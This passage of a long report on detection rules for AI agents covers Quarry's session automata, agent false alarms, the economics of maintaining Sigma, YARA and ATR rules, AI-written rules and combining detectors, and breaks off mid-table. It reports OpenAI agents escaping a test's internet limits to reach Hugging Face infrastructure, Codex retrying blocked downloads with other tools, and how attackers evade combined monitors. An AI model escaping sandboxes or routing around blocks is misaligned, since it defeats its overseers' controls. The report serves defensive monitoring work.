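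Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton processes one event at a time, and the event and the current state determine the next state. Quarry's automata are symbolic, which means a change of state can depend on a general test, such as whether a file holds credentials, as well as on an exact match.

In Cisco's published example, a rule raises an alert if an agent reads a credentials file and then makes an outside request within four steps. Six states are enough for this: "waiting", four states that count down the remaining steps, and "alert". Reading a credentials file sets the countdown to four. Any other step reduces it by one, until the automaton is waiting again. An outside request triggers the alert only during the countdown. A short session might go like this:

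| Step | Agent's action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends a request to an outside server | Waiting |
| 2 | Reads a credentials file | 4 steps left |
| 3 | Lists the files in a folder | 3 steps left |
| 4 | Runs the project's tests | 2 steps left |
| 5 | Sends a request to an outside server | Alert |

The requests in steps 1 and 5 could be identical, but only the one in step 5 raises an alert. The software stores only the automaton's current state, so a session of a million steps needs no more memory than this one. Quarry builds the automaton when it loads the rule, so it can reject a rule with faulty syntax or logic before examining any session. When a rule matches, analysts get the operations and pieces of text that triggered it, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*.

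Choosing the window's length is the difficult part. With a four-step window, the rule would miss a request made in the fifth step after the agent read the file. A longer window would catch more thefts but also flag more ordinary work. Suppose a harmless agent makes an outside request in 10% of its steps, independently of everything else. After it reads a credentials file, the chance of a false alert is 34% with a four-step window (1 − 0.9⁴) and 88% with a twenty-step one.

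Real agents would probably do worse than that, because the two steps aren't independent. Programs usually read credentials to send a request that needs them. A rule author could exempt approved servers, but every organisation would need its own list, and an agent could still send the wrong data to an approved server. Quarry lets authors specify the order of steps, but someone still has to work out which orders are harmful.

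A Quarry rule can also call a classifier. In Goodtech's example, a vision model looks for instructions hidden in an image while the rest of the rule checks the tool calls. This lets a rule cover things that nobody can describe as a text pattern, but the classifier's mistakes can then make the rule wrong. If a rule requires two classifiers to both fire, and each has 90% recall and independent errors, the rule will catch 81% of cases.

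Antipov reports that Quarry doesn't replace access controls or block every threat on its own. Other software can use its results to warn an analyst, or to block or quarantine an action. Cisco uses Quarry in its commercial product AI Defense. It recommends that people check any rule written by an AI model before letting the rule block anything.

### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why Cisco wanted rules over whole sessions. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test by getting around the limits on their internet access. They found exposed credentials and had access to Hugging Face's working infrastructure for about two and a half days. According to Antipov, investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which looked like ordinary operations. *One breach, please, and make no mistakes* (Kramarz, 2026) refers to several examples of agents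 from AI laboratories attacking public infrastructure.

Cisco's specialists used the published timeline of the incident to work out where rules might have detected the attack. When Cisco released Quarry, it had not run the tool on the real logs. The timeline analysis is weak evidence that Quarry would have worked, because anyone who knows how an attack unfolded can write a rule to match it. The timeline also leaves out harmless sessions, where the same rule might raise false alarms. A stronger test would have people write the rules without seeing the logs, then run them on the July sessions mixed with several weeks of normal agent work.

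If all 17,600 actions in the incident fell within the two and a half days, the agents together took one about every 12 seconds. Several agents were working at once, so one could have read a password that another used. A rule that followed each session separately would miss that sequence, however long its time window.

### Legitimate agents that set off alarms

For most companies that monitor agents, a more ordinary problem is that harmless agents look like intruders. Intezer, a vendor of automated alert handling, reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts from its customers. Fishbein's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI, but the monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

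Intezer classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off a detection written before AI agents existed. Another 5.8% were risks with no attacker involved, such as a coding agent running with its permission prompts switched off. Real attacks made up 0.02%, or about 15 alerts. The precision of these detections is therefore 0.02% if only attacks count as correct alerts, or nearly 6% if risks count too.

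In the noisiest detections, between 77% and 99% of the alerts were harmless. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app set off a ransomware alert at several companies. At one customer, a single detection produced 55% of all the alerts that Intezer's system had classified as critical. These were triggered by a coding agent unpacking files with a standard Windows program while setting up its working environment.

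Intezer sells a product that closes such alerts automatically, so it has a commercial interest in showing that most are noise, and its own staff did the classifying. The figures also don't measure how often agents are involved in attacks, because they exclude attacks that raised no alert. The real attacks Intezer describes were mainly phishing emails that used AI companies' names, and it found no confirmed attack by a customer's own agent.

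*When AI agents look like attackers*, from another vendor, Sophos, shows in more detail how the false alarms arise, using one week of data from Windows machines in June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the cases in which Sophos blocked something an agent had started, counted by machine. The rule that fired most often in this group detects programs that decrypt the passwords and other secrets stored in a browser. In one example, Claude Code was almost certainly just automating a browser session.

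OpenAI's coding agent Codex behaved even more like an intruder. It tried to download Python from the official website with certutil, the Windows program in the Sigma rule above, which attackers also use for downloads. Sophos blocked it. The agent tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a different Windows program, which Sophos also blocked. Trying another tool after a failure used to be a good sign that a person was directing an attack, but coding agents now do it routinely without intending to evade anything.

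The rules still match these actions as well as they did before, but a match is now weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose intruders decrypt browser passwords in half of all break-ins. If legitimate software did the same on one machine in 100,000 on a given day, an alert would multiply the odds of a break-in by 50,000. If coding agents raised that rate to one machine in 100, an alert would multiply the odds by only 50. The rule would still detect the same break-ins, but analysts would have to check a thousand times as many false alerts to find them.

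A rule could check whether an agent was responsible for an action, but this is difficult from behaviour alone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested rules on 12 agents and nine harmless workloads. A rule that looked for programs with an encrypted connection and a command shell found ten of the agents but also flagged four of the harmless workloads. On a real workstation, it also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop. The paper's own open detector, which uses behaviour but also relies on identifying the AI service a program contacts, found all 12 agents without a false alarm. Because the test included so few agents, the detector's true recall could plausibly be as low as 74%, and it can't detect an agent whose service it doesn't recognise.

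Knowing that an agent took an action doesn't show whether the action was legitimate, because harmless agents, agents run by attackers and hijacked agents can all produce the same suspicious actions (The Hacker News, 2026). A log record may name the program and the command, but it normally leaves out what the user asked for. A monitor with access to the user's messages, such as auto mode's classifier, can at least compare the action with those messages. Excluding all trusted coding agents from detection would remove many of the false alarms, but it would also hide a hijacked agent, which runs under the same name and digital signature.

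Fishbein recommends that security teams start by adjusting the noisiest old detections. Sophos has already narrowed a rule written more than five years ago to catch a way of disguising commands, because coding agents often format their commands similarly. But Sophos argues that its rule against decrypting browser passwords should fire even on a harmless agent, because the action is risky whoever starts it.

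## Who pays to write and maintain detections

Writing a detection rule takes work, but once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it with almost no effort. Economists call such things public goods and expect people to produce too few of them, because users can free ride, or benefit without contributing.

Suppose a rule takes ten hours to write and test, and would save each of 1,000 organisations one hour. The rule would save 1,000 hours in total, but an organisation that wrote it alone would lose nine hours, so all of them may wait for somebody else to do it. In general, a rule is worth writing if its total benefit to all users outweighs the work, but a self-interested organisation will write it only if its own benefit does. The most likely author is therefore an organisation that would benefit much more than most, such as a security company that can use the same rule for 50 customers.

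Maintaining a detection rule is harder to fund than writing one, because the work continues for as long as anyone runs the rule. Someone has to update it as software and attacks change, and deal with false alarms.

### How the older projects pay

Snort's owner, Sourcefire, chose to charge for immediate access to new rules. Martin Roesch had founded Sourcefire to sell products based on Snort, and other companies were selling products that included the rules its researchers wrote. In March 2005, Sourcefire moved its new rules from Snort's open-source licence to a more restrictive one. Subscribers got the rules at once, registered users got them free five days later, and competitors now needed an agreement to build them into products. Rules from outside contributors stayed open.

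Cisco bought Sourcefire in 2013 and kept the split between paying and free users, but free users now wait 30 days for new rules. Subscriptions have long been listed at $29.99 a year for personal use and $399 a year per sensor for businesses. The delay gives organisations a reason to pay without shutting out those that can't, but it leaves free users unprotected in the weeks when a new attack may be spreading fastest.

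Emerging Threats gives everyone the community's signatures immediately, but signatures from Proofpoint's own research stay in the paid set regardless of age. Cisco pays for ClamAV's signatures, which everyone receives free at the same time. It acquired the project with Sourcefire, which had bought it in 2007. Google's VirusTotal maintains the YARA engine, and its paying customers use YARA rules to search its collection of files. People outside VirusTotal write most of the rules and have to cover their own costs.

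Sigma rewards its authors mainly with credit. SigmaHQ releases its rules under the Detection Rule License 1.1, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. In return, people who share a rule must keep the author's name on it, and any alert the rule produces must also include the name. The licence doesn't require anyone to contribute improvements.

Companies contribute anyway when they need the rules themselves. SigmaHQ's list of products that use Sigma includes IBM's QRadar, the rule marketplace SOC Prime, and two products from the security company Nextron. One of them, Aurora, runs Sigma rules on individual computers. In November 2021, Florian Roth of Nextron corrected a public rule that was raising false alarms, with the note "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora". Nextron had a commercial reason to make the correction, and every other user of the rule got it free.

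### Copies that nobody maintains

*Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories. Grouping nearly identical rules left about 94,400 distinct ones, with an average of 89 copies each. (The paper gives the duplicated share as 89%, but its counts imply 99%.) Ten rule authors accounted for 80% of all adoption, measured by how often their rules appeared across the repositories.

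People usually paste a rule into their own repository instead of linking to the original, so later corrections don't reach the copy. Half the repositories had not changed for at least 782 days, and the typical copy was added 4.2 years after the rule first appeared. These figures overstate neglect in the collections that security teams rely on, because they also include many abandoned personal projects on GitHub. But they show that a rule's popularity is a poor guide to whether anyone maintains it.

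Copying also spreads rules that work badly. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues examined 14,595 rules that at least three repositories had adopted. The rules averaged 99.45 out of 100 on an automatic quality check, yet one of them, contentis_base64, produced 1,337 false positives on about 2,000 harmless files. Its name suggests that its author only wanted to recognise a common way of encoding data, which would be useful as part of a larger rule. Someone who copies it into a malware scanner along with thousands of other rules may never realise that it wasn't meant to detect malware by itself.

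### What paid intelligence adds

Paying for threat intelligence may not show an organisation most of what attackers are doing. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading vendors. An indicator is a specific sign of an attack, such as an internet address or the hash of a malicious file. The vendors' indicators hardly overlapped with each other or with four large free feeds. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%.

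If both vendors drew their indicators independently from the same pool, the share of one vendor's indicators that the other also had is an estimate of how much of the pool the other found. By this estimate, each vendor saw only a few per cent of those groups' activity. The assumption is doubtful because vendors have different customers and may look for different things, but the low overlap still makes it unlikely that either feed was close to complete.

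Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. These customers seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time than about coverage. A short feed with explanations can be worth buying even if it misses many threats, because analysts would have to investigate every extra alert from a longer feed.

The comparison is six years old and concerns indicators, which go out of date faster than rules about behaviour. Later research on rules suggests something similar. In a study that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran summarise, Vermeer and colleagues followed 130,000 network detection rules across hundreds of networks monitored by one security provider, and found almost no overlap between different organisations' rule sets. Virkud and colleagues compared three commercial rule sets with Sigma and found that the same threats had different ATT&CK labels in different products.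 A buyer therefore can't reliably compare two products by counting the techniques their vendors say they cover.

### How public rules change after release

Public repositories record every change to a rule, so researchers can measure upkeep. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, studied the histories of 6,859 rules, 4,204 from Sigma and 2,655 from Splunk Security Content, a free collection for Splunk users. They reduced each version of a rule to a tree of tests joined by "and", "or" and "not", then compared the trees. Most of the 146,566 revisions changed only things like descriptions or formatting, while 12,902 changed the tests.

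About 56% of the rules in each collection had at least one such change, typically two. Nearly a third of the rules that were at least three years old had their logic edited by maintainers more than two years after release.

Although the percentages are similar, changes to Sigma's rules peaked around 2022 and then fell sharply, while changes to Splunk's continued and surged around 2025. The study doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that a company can assign staff to maintenance, while volunteers may lose interest. Sigma's rules may also have needed fewer repairs after the peak.

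Long and Evans used GPT-5 to classify the purpose of each change. In Sigma, 41.3% of changes extended coverage and 30.2% reduced false positives, with most of the rest mixed or unclear. Of the Sigma rules that had changed, 29.8% had switched between the two aims at least once. The median gap was 32 days between false-positive fixes and 125 days between extensions. One would expect this difference if false alarms prompt people to act and missed attacks don't.

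Maintainers can switch a rule back and forth for years because the choice depends on how many false alarms and missed attacks each version produces in real organisations, and the repository contains no such data. One Splunk rule, for example, looks for a new local administrator account, which produces one log event when someone creates the account and another when someone gives it administrator rights. The maintainers changed the rule from firing on either event to requiring both, changed it back, and tried a compromise 13 months later.

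### The exclusion ratchet

When maintainers reversed a structural change to a Sigma rule in the next version, they typically did so within five days. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran set out to study the changes that nobody reversed, which that figure leaves out. They searched the same 8,234 changes to Sigma's logic, made over nine years, for added exclusions.

Their test uses three counts from each version of a rule: the number of tests in its exclusions (E_p), the number of values listed in those tests (E_v), and the number of tests that select suspicious events (S_p). With Δ for the change from one version to the next, a revision adds an exclusion if

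(ΔE_p > 0, or ΔE_p = 0 and ΔE_v > 0) and ΔS_p ≤ 0

The correction that came from Aurora is an example. The rule detects programs that read the memory of a Windows process holding login credentials, and Roth added a fourth program to the list it ignores. This added an excluded value without changing the number of tests, so the revision counts as an added exclusion. About 31% of added exclusions took this form, and comparing only the rules' structure would miss them.

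Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The exclusions changed in 559 rules. By the end of the study, 481 of those rules had more exclusions than at the start and 37 had fewer.

To find out how long exclusions last, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had to allow for the many that were still in place when their data ended in April 2026. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial:

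S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of exclusions that survive to age t. For each age up to t at which maintainers removed any exclusions, dᵢ is the number they removed and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before. Multiplying the terms together counts a recent exclusion for the time it has been observed, without assuming that it will last.

| Age of exclusion | Share still in force |
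|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

A plausible reason is that people usually review a rule when it produces an alert. An exclusion stops those alerts, so nothing prompts anyone to check whether it still makes sense. People add exclusions to fix noisy rules, but no one is responsible for removing them later.

Maintainers don't seem to give priority to the exclusions that matter most. Of Sigma's 329 attack techniques, 84 are each covered by only one rule. Maintainers had added 71 exclusions to these rules, and 63 were still there. These exclusions lasted about as long as the others (p = 0.49), but with only 71 of them, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

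The risk from an exclusion depends on whether an attacker can exploit it. An unprivileged process could satisfy 64.1% of path-based exclusions, while another 33.0% named protected folders that only a privileged user can write to. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting a review with the 657 of 5,336 excluded values (12.3%) that are both open to unprivileged processes and broad, meaning that they cover a whole group of files.

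One rule in the study detects programs that load a Windows component for making backup copies of disks. Backup software does this, and so does ransomware before it encrypts files. The rule had acquired 27 exclusions. Only three disappeared, and a maintainer had rewritten those in a slightly different form. One of the remaining exclusions covers everything in the Program Files folder. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace it with the specific applications they run. But it had stayed unchanged in the public version for three and a half years, so an organisation that installs the collection without reading it excludes the whole folder.

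These findings cover only exclusions, so they don't show that Sigma's rules detect less overall than they used to. Maintainers often widen a rule by adding another suspicious command, which the test doesn't count as withdrawing an exclusion. Long and Evans classified more changes as extending coverage than as reducing false positives. A rule can therefore detect more attacks than it did at first even as its list of exclusions grows.

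The counts are also approximate. One of the researchers checked 120 revisions by hand and couldn't decide on 27. Among the rest, the researcher agreed with 83% of those the test had identified as added exclusions. If that rate holds throughout, about 1,359 of the 1,642 were correctly identified. The study also didn't look at any organisation's own copy of the rules, where local staff may have removed exclusions or added more.

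### Whether closed classifiers drift too

A vendor's classifier has no list of exclusions, but the vendor is under the same pressure, because customers complain when the classifier blocks harmless work and usually don't know when it misses an attack. For example, when Fable 5's safeguards began to divert far fewer biology questions in August 2026, users could notice the change but had no direct way to tell whether the classifier also let more harmful requests through.

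Retraining a classifier can reduce false positives and misses at the same time. Anthropic's later weapons classifiers refused fewer ordinary requests and held up at least as well against attacks. A vendor can also save every attack it has seen and test each new version against all of them before release, which would reveal a loss of recall. Maintainers of public rules could do the same, but Sigma, unlike ATR, doesn't require every rule to include test cases.

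Outsiders can count Sigma's exclusions because every version is public, but a vendor may replace a classifier without announcing it or keeping the old one available for comparison. To track changes in a closed classifier, independent testers would have to send the same harmful requests to every version over several years, and might lose their account for doing so. The Sigma figures don't show whether closed classifiers drift in the same way. A vendor could show whether its own classifier does by publishing recall and false positive rates on a fixed private test set with each update.

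### Who looks after the rules for agents

According to its README, Agent Threat Rules had only one maintainer in mid-2026, Adam Lin, and the nine-seat committee meant to take over its governance didn't yet exist. Lin wrote in a funding request on Manifund that he was paying for the work from his savings and wanted to bring in one or two more maintainers.

The project's users are much better funded. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents copies the rules every week, Cisco uses the full set in AI Defense, and the parent company of the antivirus brands Norton and Avast has also adopted a set, as Help Net Security reported. Organisations add themselves to the project's list of adopters without approval, so the list doesn't show how much any of them relies on the rules.

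Companies can sponsor ATR for between $5 and $5,000 a month. The README says that $2,000 a month would cover basic costs and that $8,000 would pay for a second maintainer, which would address the risk that most worries corporate sponsors. Two sponsors at $5,000 would cover the $8,000. In June 2026, the project's page on Open Collective, a site that handles money for open projects, listed one contributor. A company that uses ATR would benefit just as much from a second maintainer if another company paid.

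ATR has two ways to make paying worthwhile for a single company. One is a partnership contract, which costs from $20,000 to more than $200,000 a year. The partner gets a named contact, updates within 24 hours for serious new flaws, and credit on rules it helps write. Partners are paying for service and certainty, since everyone else still gets the rules.

The other is PanGuard, a commercial product based on ATR that Lin also founded. In another request on Manifund, he disclosed this as a conflict of interest, said PanGuard had no revenue yet, and promised to spend the grant only on the open project. A successful product would give Lin a lasting reason to maintain the rules, but it could also give him a reason to keep the best new ones for customers, as Sourcefire did in 2005. ATR's licence guarantees that people can go on using the rules already published, but it can't require anyone to publish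 new ones.

Larger vendors give rules away for a similar commercial reason, which is that free rules make their paid products more useful. Splunk publishes its rules in its own query language, so they are most useful to Splunk customers. Cisco released Quarry free but also uses it in AI Defense, so any rules that outsiders write for Quarry could improve AI Defense. Such vendors are probably the most dependable source of money for public agent rules, because they benefit from the rules themselves. However, they will tend to maintain the rules their own products need, and may stop when a product is discontinued.

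### What it costs to check every action

A written rule costs very little to run, but a classifier needs computing power for every check. If an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, the classifier reads 5,000 tokens for each one, and a million tokens cost $1, the classifier would cost $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year. Claude Code's auto mode reduces this cost by skipping the check for file reads and other low-risk actions. A company that runs the agent's model itself can save far more by screening the model's activations first, as Anthropic does.

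Labour can easily cost more than computing. ATR's strictest set of rules would send the same organisation about 240 false alerts a day. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, reviewing them would take 20 hours and, at $60 an hour, cost $1,200 a day, more than twice the cost of the classifier. This estimate depends on the assumptions, and the labour cost would be close to zero if the agent could handle a refusal without a person's help. But if people have to review too many false alerts, paying for a more precise detector may cost less than using free rules.

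### AI-written rules

AI models could make rules cheaper to write. *RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice as between senior analysts, who write good rules quickly but are expensive, and junior analysts, who take longer and make more mistakes. Much of the work is turning a written attack report into exact tests on log fields. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSigma, which divides an attack report into steps and finds the closest existing Sigma rule for each one. One model adapts that rule and another criticises the result until it passes. AutoSigma therefore depends on the public collection for its starting points.

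*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general models do the whole job of writing a detection. The researchers, from Microsoft, attacked Linux machines, Azure's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. They gave each model the resulting logs, a library of threat reports and tools for searching both. The model had to write a Sigma rule and a working query for Microsoft's log systems. The quality of the final detection counted for 65% of the score, and intermediate steps, such as finding the right report, counted for the rest.

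The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1 on 50 tasks. It earned about 76% of the points for intermediate steps but only 57% for the final detection, so it was better at research than at writing the rule. The average score across all models was 0.585 on the Linux tasks and 0.282 on the cloud tasks, which involved several steps recorded in different logs. Short guidance from human experts raised one small model's score from 0.371 to 0.432. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

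Small models can also learn the format well. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples made from SigmaHQ's rules. It scored 8.17 on held-out rules, compared with 7.88 for the best general-purpose model tested and 4.61 for the same model before this training. An organisation can run it on its own machines, without sending logs to an AI company. However, the task was easier than CTI-REALM's because the prompt already contained the log source, the field names and some of the values from the correct rule. Several of the other models wrote valid Sigma files with weak detection logic, so a rule that passes a format check may still be poor.

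All this lowers the cost of writing detections more than the cost of maintaining them. Wang and colleagues found that models had trouble with field names and conditions, so a person still has to check the output. Davaslioglu and Kompella expect an analyst to run each draft on old logs and adjust its filters. Even careful testing before release can't reveal every problem. The logs in CTI-REALM cover one to three days, but the median Sigma rule was 492 days old when a maintainer added an exclusion.

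Writing rules faster may even increase the maintenance burden. ATR added almost 190 rules within a week in June 2026, with help from language models. Any of them may later need correcting, and the project had only one maintainer to do it.

An AI model could do some of the maintenance, such as sorting exclusions by how broad and how exposed they are, or trying variants of an attack to find what a rule misses. But to decide whether an exclusion is still justified, it would need information about which software an organisation runs and what caused its past alerts. An organisation could give an agent this information and have it tune the rules privately. Contributing the improvements to the public collection would take extra work, such as removing confidential details, and most of the benefit would go to others.

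## Combining and reusing public rules and private classifiers

An organisation can use both public rules and private classifiers if the parts combine well. Many organisations already use written rules and trained models together. Snort runs a trained model alongside its rules. Microsoft says the policy engine in Microsoft Foundry, its service for building agents, applies fixed rules, classifiers and language models' judgments. Help Net Security reported that ATR's maintainers recommend pairing their rules with sandboxes (isolated places to run code) and human review of risky actions.

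How well public rules and private classifiers combine depends on the purpose. A rule is easiest to move between products that record events in the same way. Combining several detectors into one decision works best when they make different mistakes. Organisations that exchange findings have to agree on names for those findings.

### Converting a rule for another product

A Sigma rule uses Sigma's own names for log fields, and every SIEM has different ones. Most converters use a software library called pySigma, which works in two stages. It first replaces Sigma's field names with the product's, then writes the conditions in the product's query language. For Microsoft Defender, the certutil rule's `Image` becomes `FolderPath`, `OriginalFileName` becomes `ProcessVersionInfoOriginalFileName`, and `CommandLine` becomes `ProcessCommandLine`. Leaving out the alternative dash characters, the result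 looks roughly like this:

```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where FolderPath endswith "\\certutil.exe"
    or ProcessVersionInfoOriginalFileName =~ "CertUtil.exe"
| where ProcessCommandLine contains "-encode"
```

The query keeps the rule's logic, (P1 OR P2) AND P3, but omits the warning about legitimate encoding and the author's name. Sigma's licence requires alerts to include the author's name, so the operator has to add it separately.

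Other rules lose more in conversion. Some query languages have no equivalent for correlation rules, so the converter rejects them. SigmaHQ also publishes placeholder rules, which organisations complete at conversion, for example by filling in a list of their administrators. Two organisations can therefore convert the same rule into different detections.

A wrong field name is harder to notice because, in many products, a query for a field that doesn't exist returns no results and no error, just as a correct query does when there are no attacks. The only reliable check is to carry out the action, such as encoding a harmless file with certutil, and see whether it triggers the alert.

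ATR's rules can change even more when they are converted. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for enforcing policies on agents, includes an example script that translates them into its own policy format. According to the example's guide, the script turns a rule's severity into a priority number, uses its category to choose which field to check, and makes each of its conditions a separate rule. A later version of the script turned 421 ATR files into 1,681 rules. If an original rule required several conditions to be met together, each of the resulting rules could fire on its own.

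The example also comes with a ready-made policy of 15 rules, each of which denies any request it matches. One rule's label refers to privilege escalation through tool names, but the rule checks what the user typed. It looks for strings such as "shell", "terminal" and "exec", even inside longer words, so a request beginning with "Executive summary" would be refused with a message about a critical attempt to escalate privileges. The pattern might be reasonable for tool names, but it makes little sense for ordinary sentences.

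### Whether agent logs have a common schema

Rules for agents would be easier to move between products if those products recorded agents' actions under a common schema, an agreed set of field names and structures. Mooney explains in *MCP security risks* that MCP leaves logging to whoever builds each server. Outside providers' logs differ in format, fields and detail, so what a rule can detect depends on what the provider chose to record. Mooney works for Datadog, which sells a SIEM, but anyone writing rules for several MCP servers would have this problem.

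Two open projects are trying to fix this in different ways. OpenTelemetry standardises the records that software produces about its own operation, mainly to help developers find faults. Its conventions for AI give standard names to agents, models and tool calls. Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions still had "Development" status, so names and structures could change, and that the project had no public timetable for stabilising them. Greptime nevertheless thought the main concepts were settled enough to build on. In June, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository, which still had no official release on August 21, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

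The other project, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), began with security logs. AWS and Splunk announced it in 2022, and its 2025 versions added ways to trace an AI assistant's tool calls, according to VentureBeat. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* describes version 1.8.0, released on March 16, 2026, which added fields for the AI model, the role of each message and the number of tokens. The International Telecommunication Union's member states supported OCSF in December 2025, and its ratification as an international standard was planned for June 2026.

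lmodel's listing of the OCSF schema shows that the new fields can extend ordinary records of program starts. This could help with false alarms that coding agents cause, because a single record could contain both a suspicious command and the model behind it. But the product that writes the record would have to know that an agent was responsible and fill in the fields.

OCSF is further along than OpenTelemetry because its AI fields are part of a numbered release and its maintainers promise backward compatibility. But it has competitors, including Microsoft's separate schema for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* extends OCSF's records of API calls to cover agents' tool use, and *AI Security Events* (2025), a draft for an internet standard, proposes five more categories of event to complement OCSF and two older formats. Even the field for a tool's name differs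 between OpenTelemetry's conventions, which use `gen_ai.tool.name`, and Mooney's example rules, which use `metadata.tool.name`. The maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together, which may eventually reduce the number of translations needed between schemas.

Even if everyone agreed on names, information that a rule needs could still be missing. OpenTelemetry makes recording a tool call's arguments optional. These can contain private data, but a rule about dangerous arguments can't work without them. TinyFish points out that the conventions identify the agent's software but not who authorised the agent or within what limits. Without those limits, a monitor can't detect whether an agent has overstepped them.

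### ATR's adopters

ATR is the best test of whether companies will reuse public rules for agents. The project's README describes the format as in production at Microsoft, Cisco and MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, and its Open Collective page adds OWASP. Adopters put themselves on ATR's list, so what they have done with the rules needs a closer look.

Microsoft has been more cautious than ATR's description suggests. In May 2026, Adam Lin (eeee2345 on GitHub) proposed adding an ATR importer to the main command-line program of Microsoft's toolkit. The maintainer who reviewed it, imran-siddique, called the implementation solid but refused to let the core program depend on an outside project. Lin moved the importer to the examples folder, and the maintainer accepted it on May 18. The accepted example and the toolkit's weekly copying of ATR's rules don't show that the rules protect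 users who haven't chosen to load them.

MISP uses the rules as labels that analysts can attach to incident reports. In June 2026, its collection of labels listed 336 ATR rules, each with its category and severity. The labels help people describe attacks consistently, but they don't detect anything. The list was also out of date, since ATR's June 11 release had 464 rules.

According to Agent Threat Rules, Cisco runs the full rule pack in its scanner for agent skills, and Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast, accepted the rules into a product called Sage. Sage already had 313 rules for dangerous commands. Lin's proposal to the Sage team offered 108 more for the layer above commands, so that if a tool description told an agent to run a malicious command, Sage could catch the description before the agent issued the command. This division of labour is sensible, but an accepted proposal shows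 only that a company wanted the rules available, and none of these accounts gives the number of attacks the rules have caught in use.

### The arithmetic of combined detectors

Suppose one detector has a recall of 60% and another 50%, each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, and their errors are independent. If a monitor alerts when either fires, it misses only the attacks that both miss, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Its recall is therefore 80%, and its false positive rate is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. If the monitor requires both to fire, recall falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and the false positive rate to 0.005², or 0.0025%. For an organisation whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, that gives:

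| The monitor alerts when | Harmful actions caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% detector fires | 6 | 500 | 1.2% |
| The 50% detector fires | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |
| Either fires | 8 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Both fire | 3 | 2.5 | 55% |

Alerting when either the rules or the classifier flags an action would suit a monitor that only tells the agent to try something else. Requiring both to flag it makes more sense if each alert wakes an analyst, provided that something else catches the seven harmful actions that requiring both would miss.

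Real detectors rarely make independent errors. If they fire at rates a and b, and ρ is the correlation between them (0 if they are independent), the chance that both fire is

P(both) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the detectors greatly changes the smallest rates. If an alert requires only one detector to fire, recall falls slightly, from 80% to about 78%. But if it requires both, the false positive rate rises from 0.0025% to about 0.052%, which means 52 false alerts a day instead of 2.5, and precision falls from 55% to about 6%. A vendor that multiplies two small false positive rates is probably promising far fewer false alerts than its customers will see.

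Rules and classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Their developers often study the same public collections of attacks, so they may overlook the same unfamiliar ones. A classifier that learns from the rules, as AMIDES does, can miss some of the same attacks they do. When a harmless coding agent decrypts browser passwords, a rule and a classifier may well both flag it as theft.

Attackers can also deliberately make both detectors fail. If a monitor raises an alert only when a public rule and a private classifier both flag an action, an attacker who evades the rule evades the monitor, and keeping the classifier secret doesn't help. If either one can raise an alert, the attacker has to evade both. A monitor should therefore act on the classifier's alert even when the public rule doesn't match.

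The same applies when a detector that uses little compute decides which actions a more compute-intensive one will check, because the second detector never checks an action that the first one clears. Anthropic reduces this risk by having its probe escalate far more traffic than the system finally blocks. Written rules could serve as the first detector only if they were similarly broad.

Someone also has to specify how the verdicts combine. Quarry lets a rule call a classifier. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a portable file that defines where, when and how an agent's policies apply. Microsoft introduced it because developers had scattered their controls across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines. The file can describe a combination clearly, but the operator still has to measure how often the detectors fail together.

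### Treating a match as evidence

*The Devil Wears Markdown*, from November 2026, tests a system in which a language model decides whether an agent skill is malicious, using matches from public rules as one kind of evidence.

The researchers rated the severity of each of their 58,674 public rules as low, medium or high. For example, a rule that matches access to a common system folder is rated low because harmless programs routinely access such folders.

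Next, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. It has instructions to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped, while other software records the programs, files and network connections involved. A larger system of language models then reads the skill and the evidence and gives a verdict.

The researchers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they hadn't used in development. They ran it with and without each kind of evidence:

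| Evidence given to the language models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
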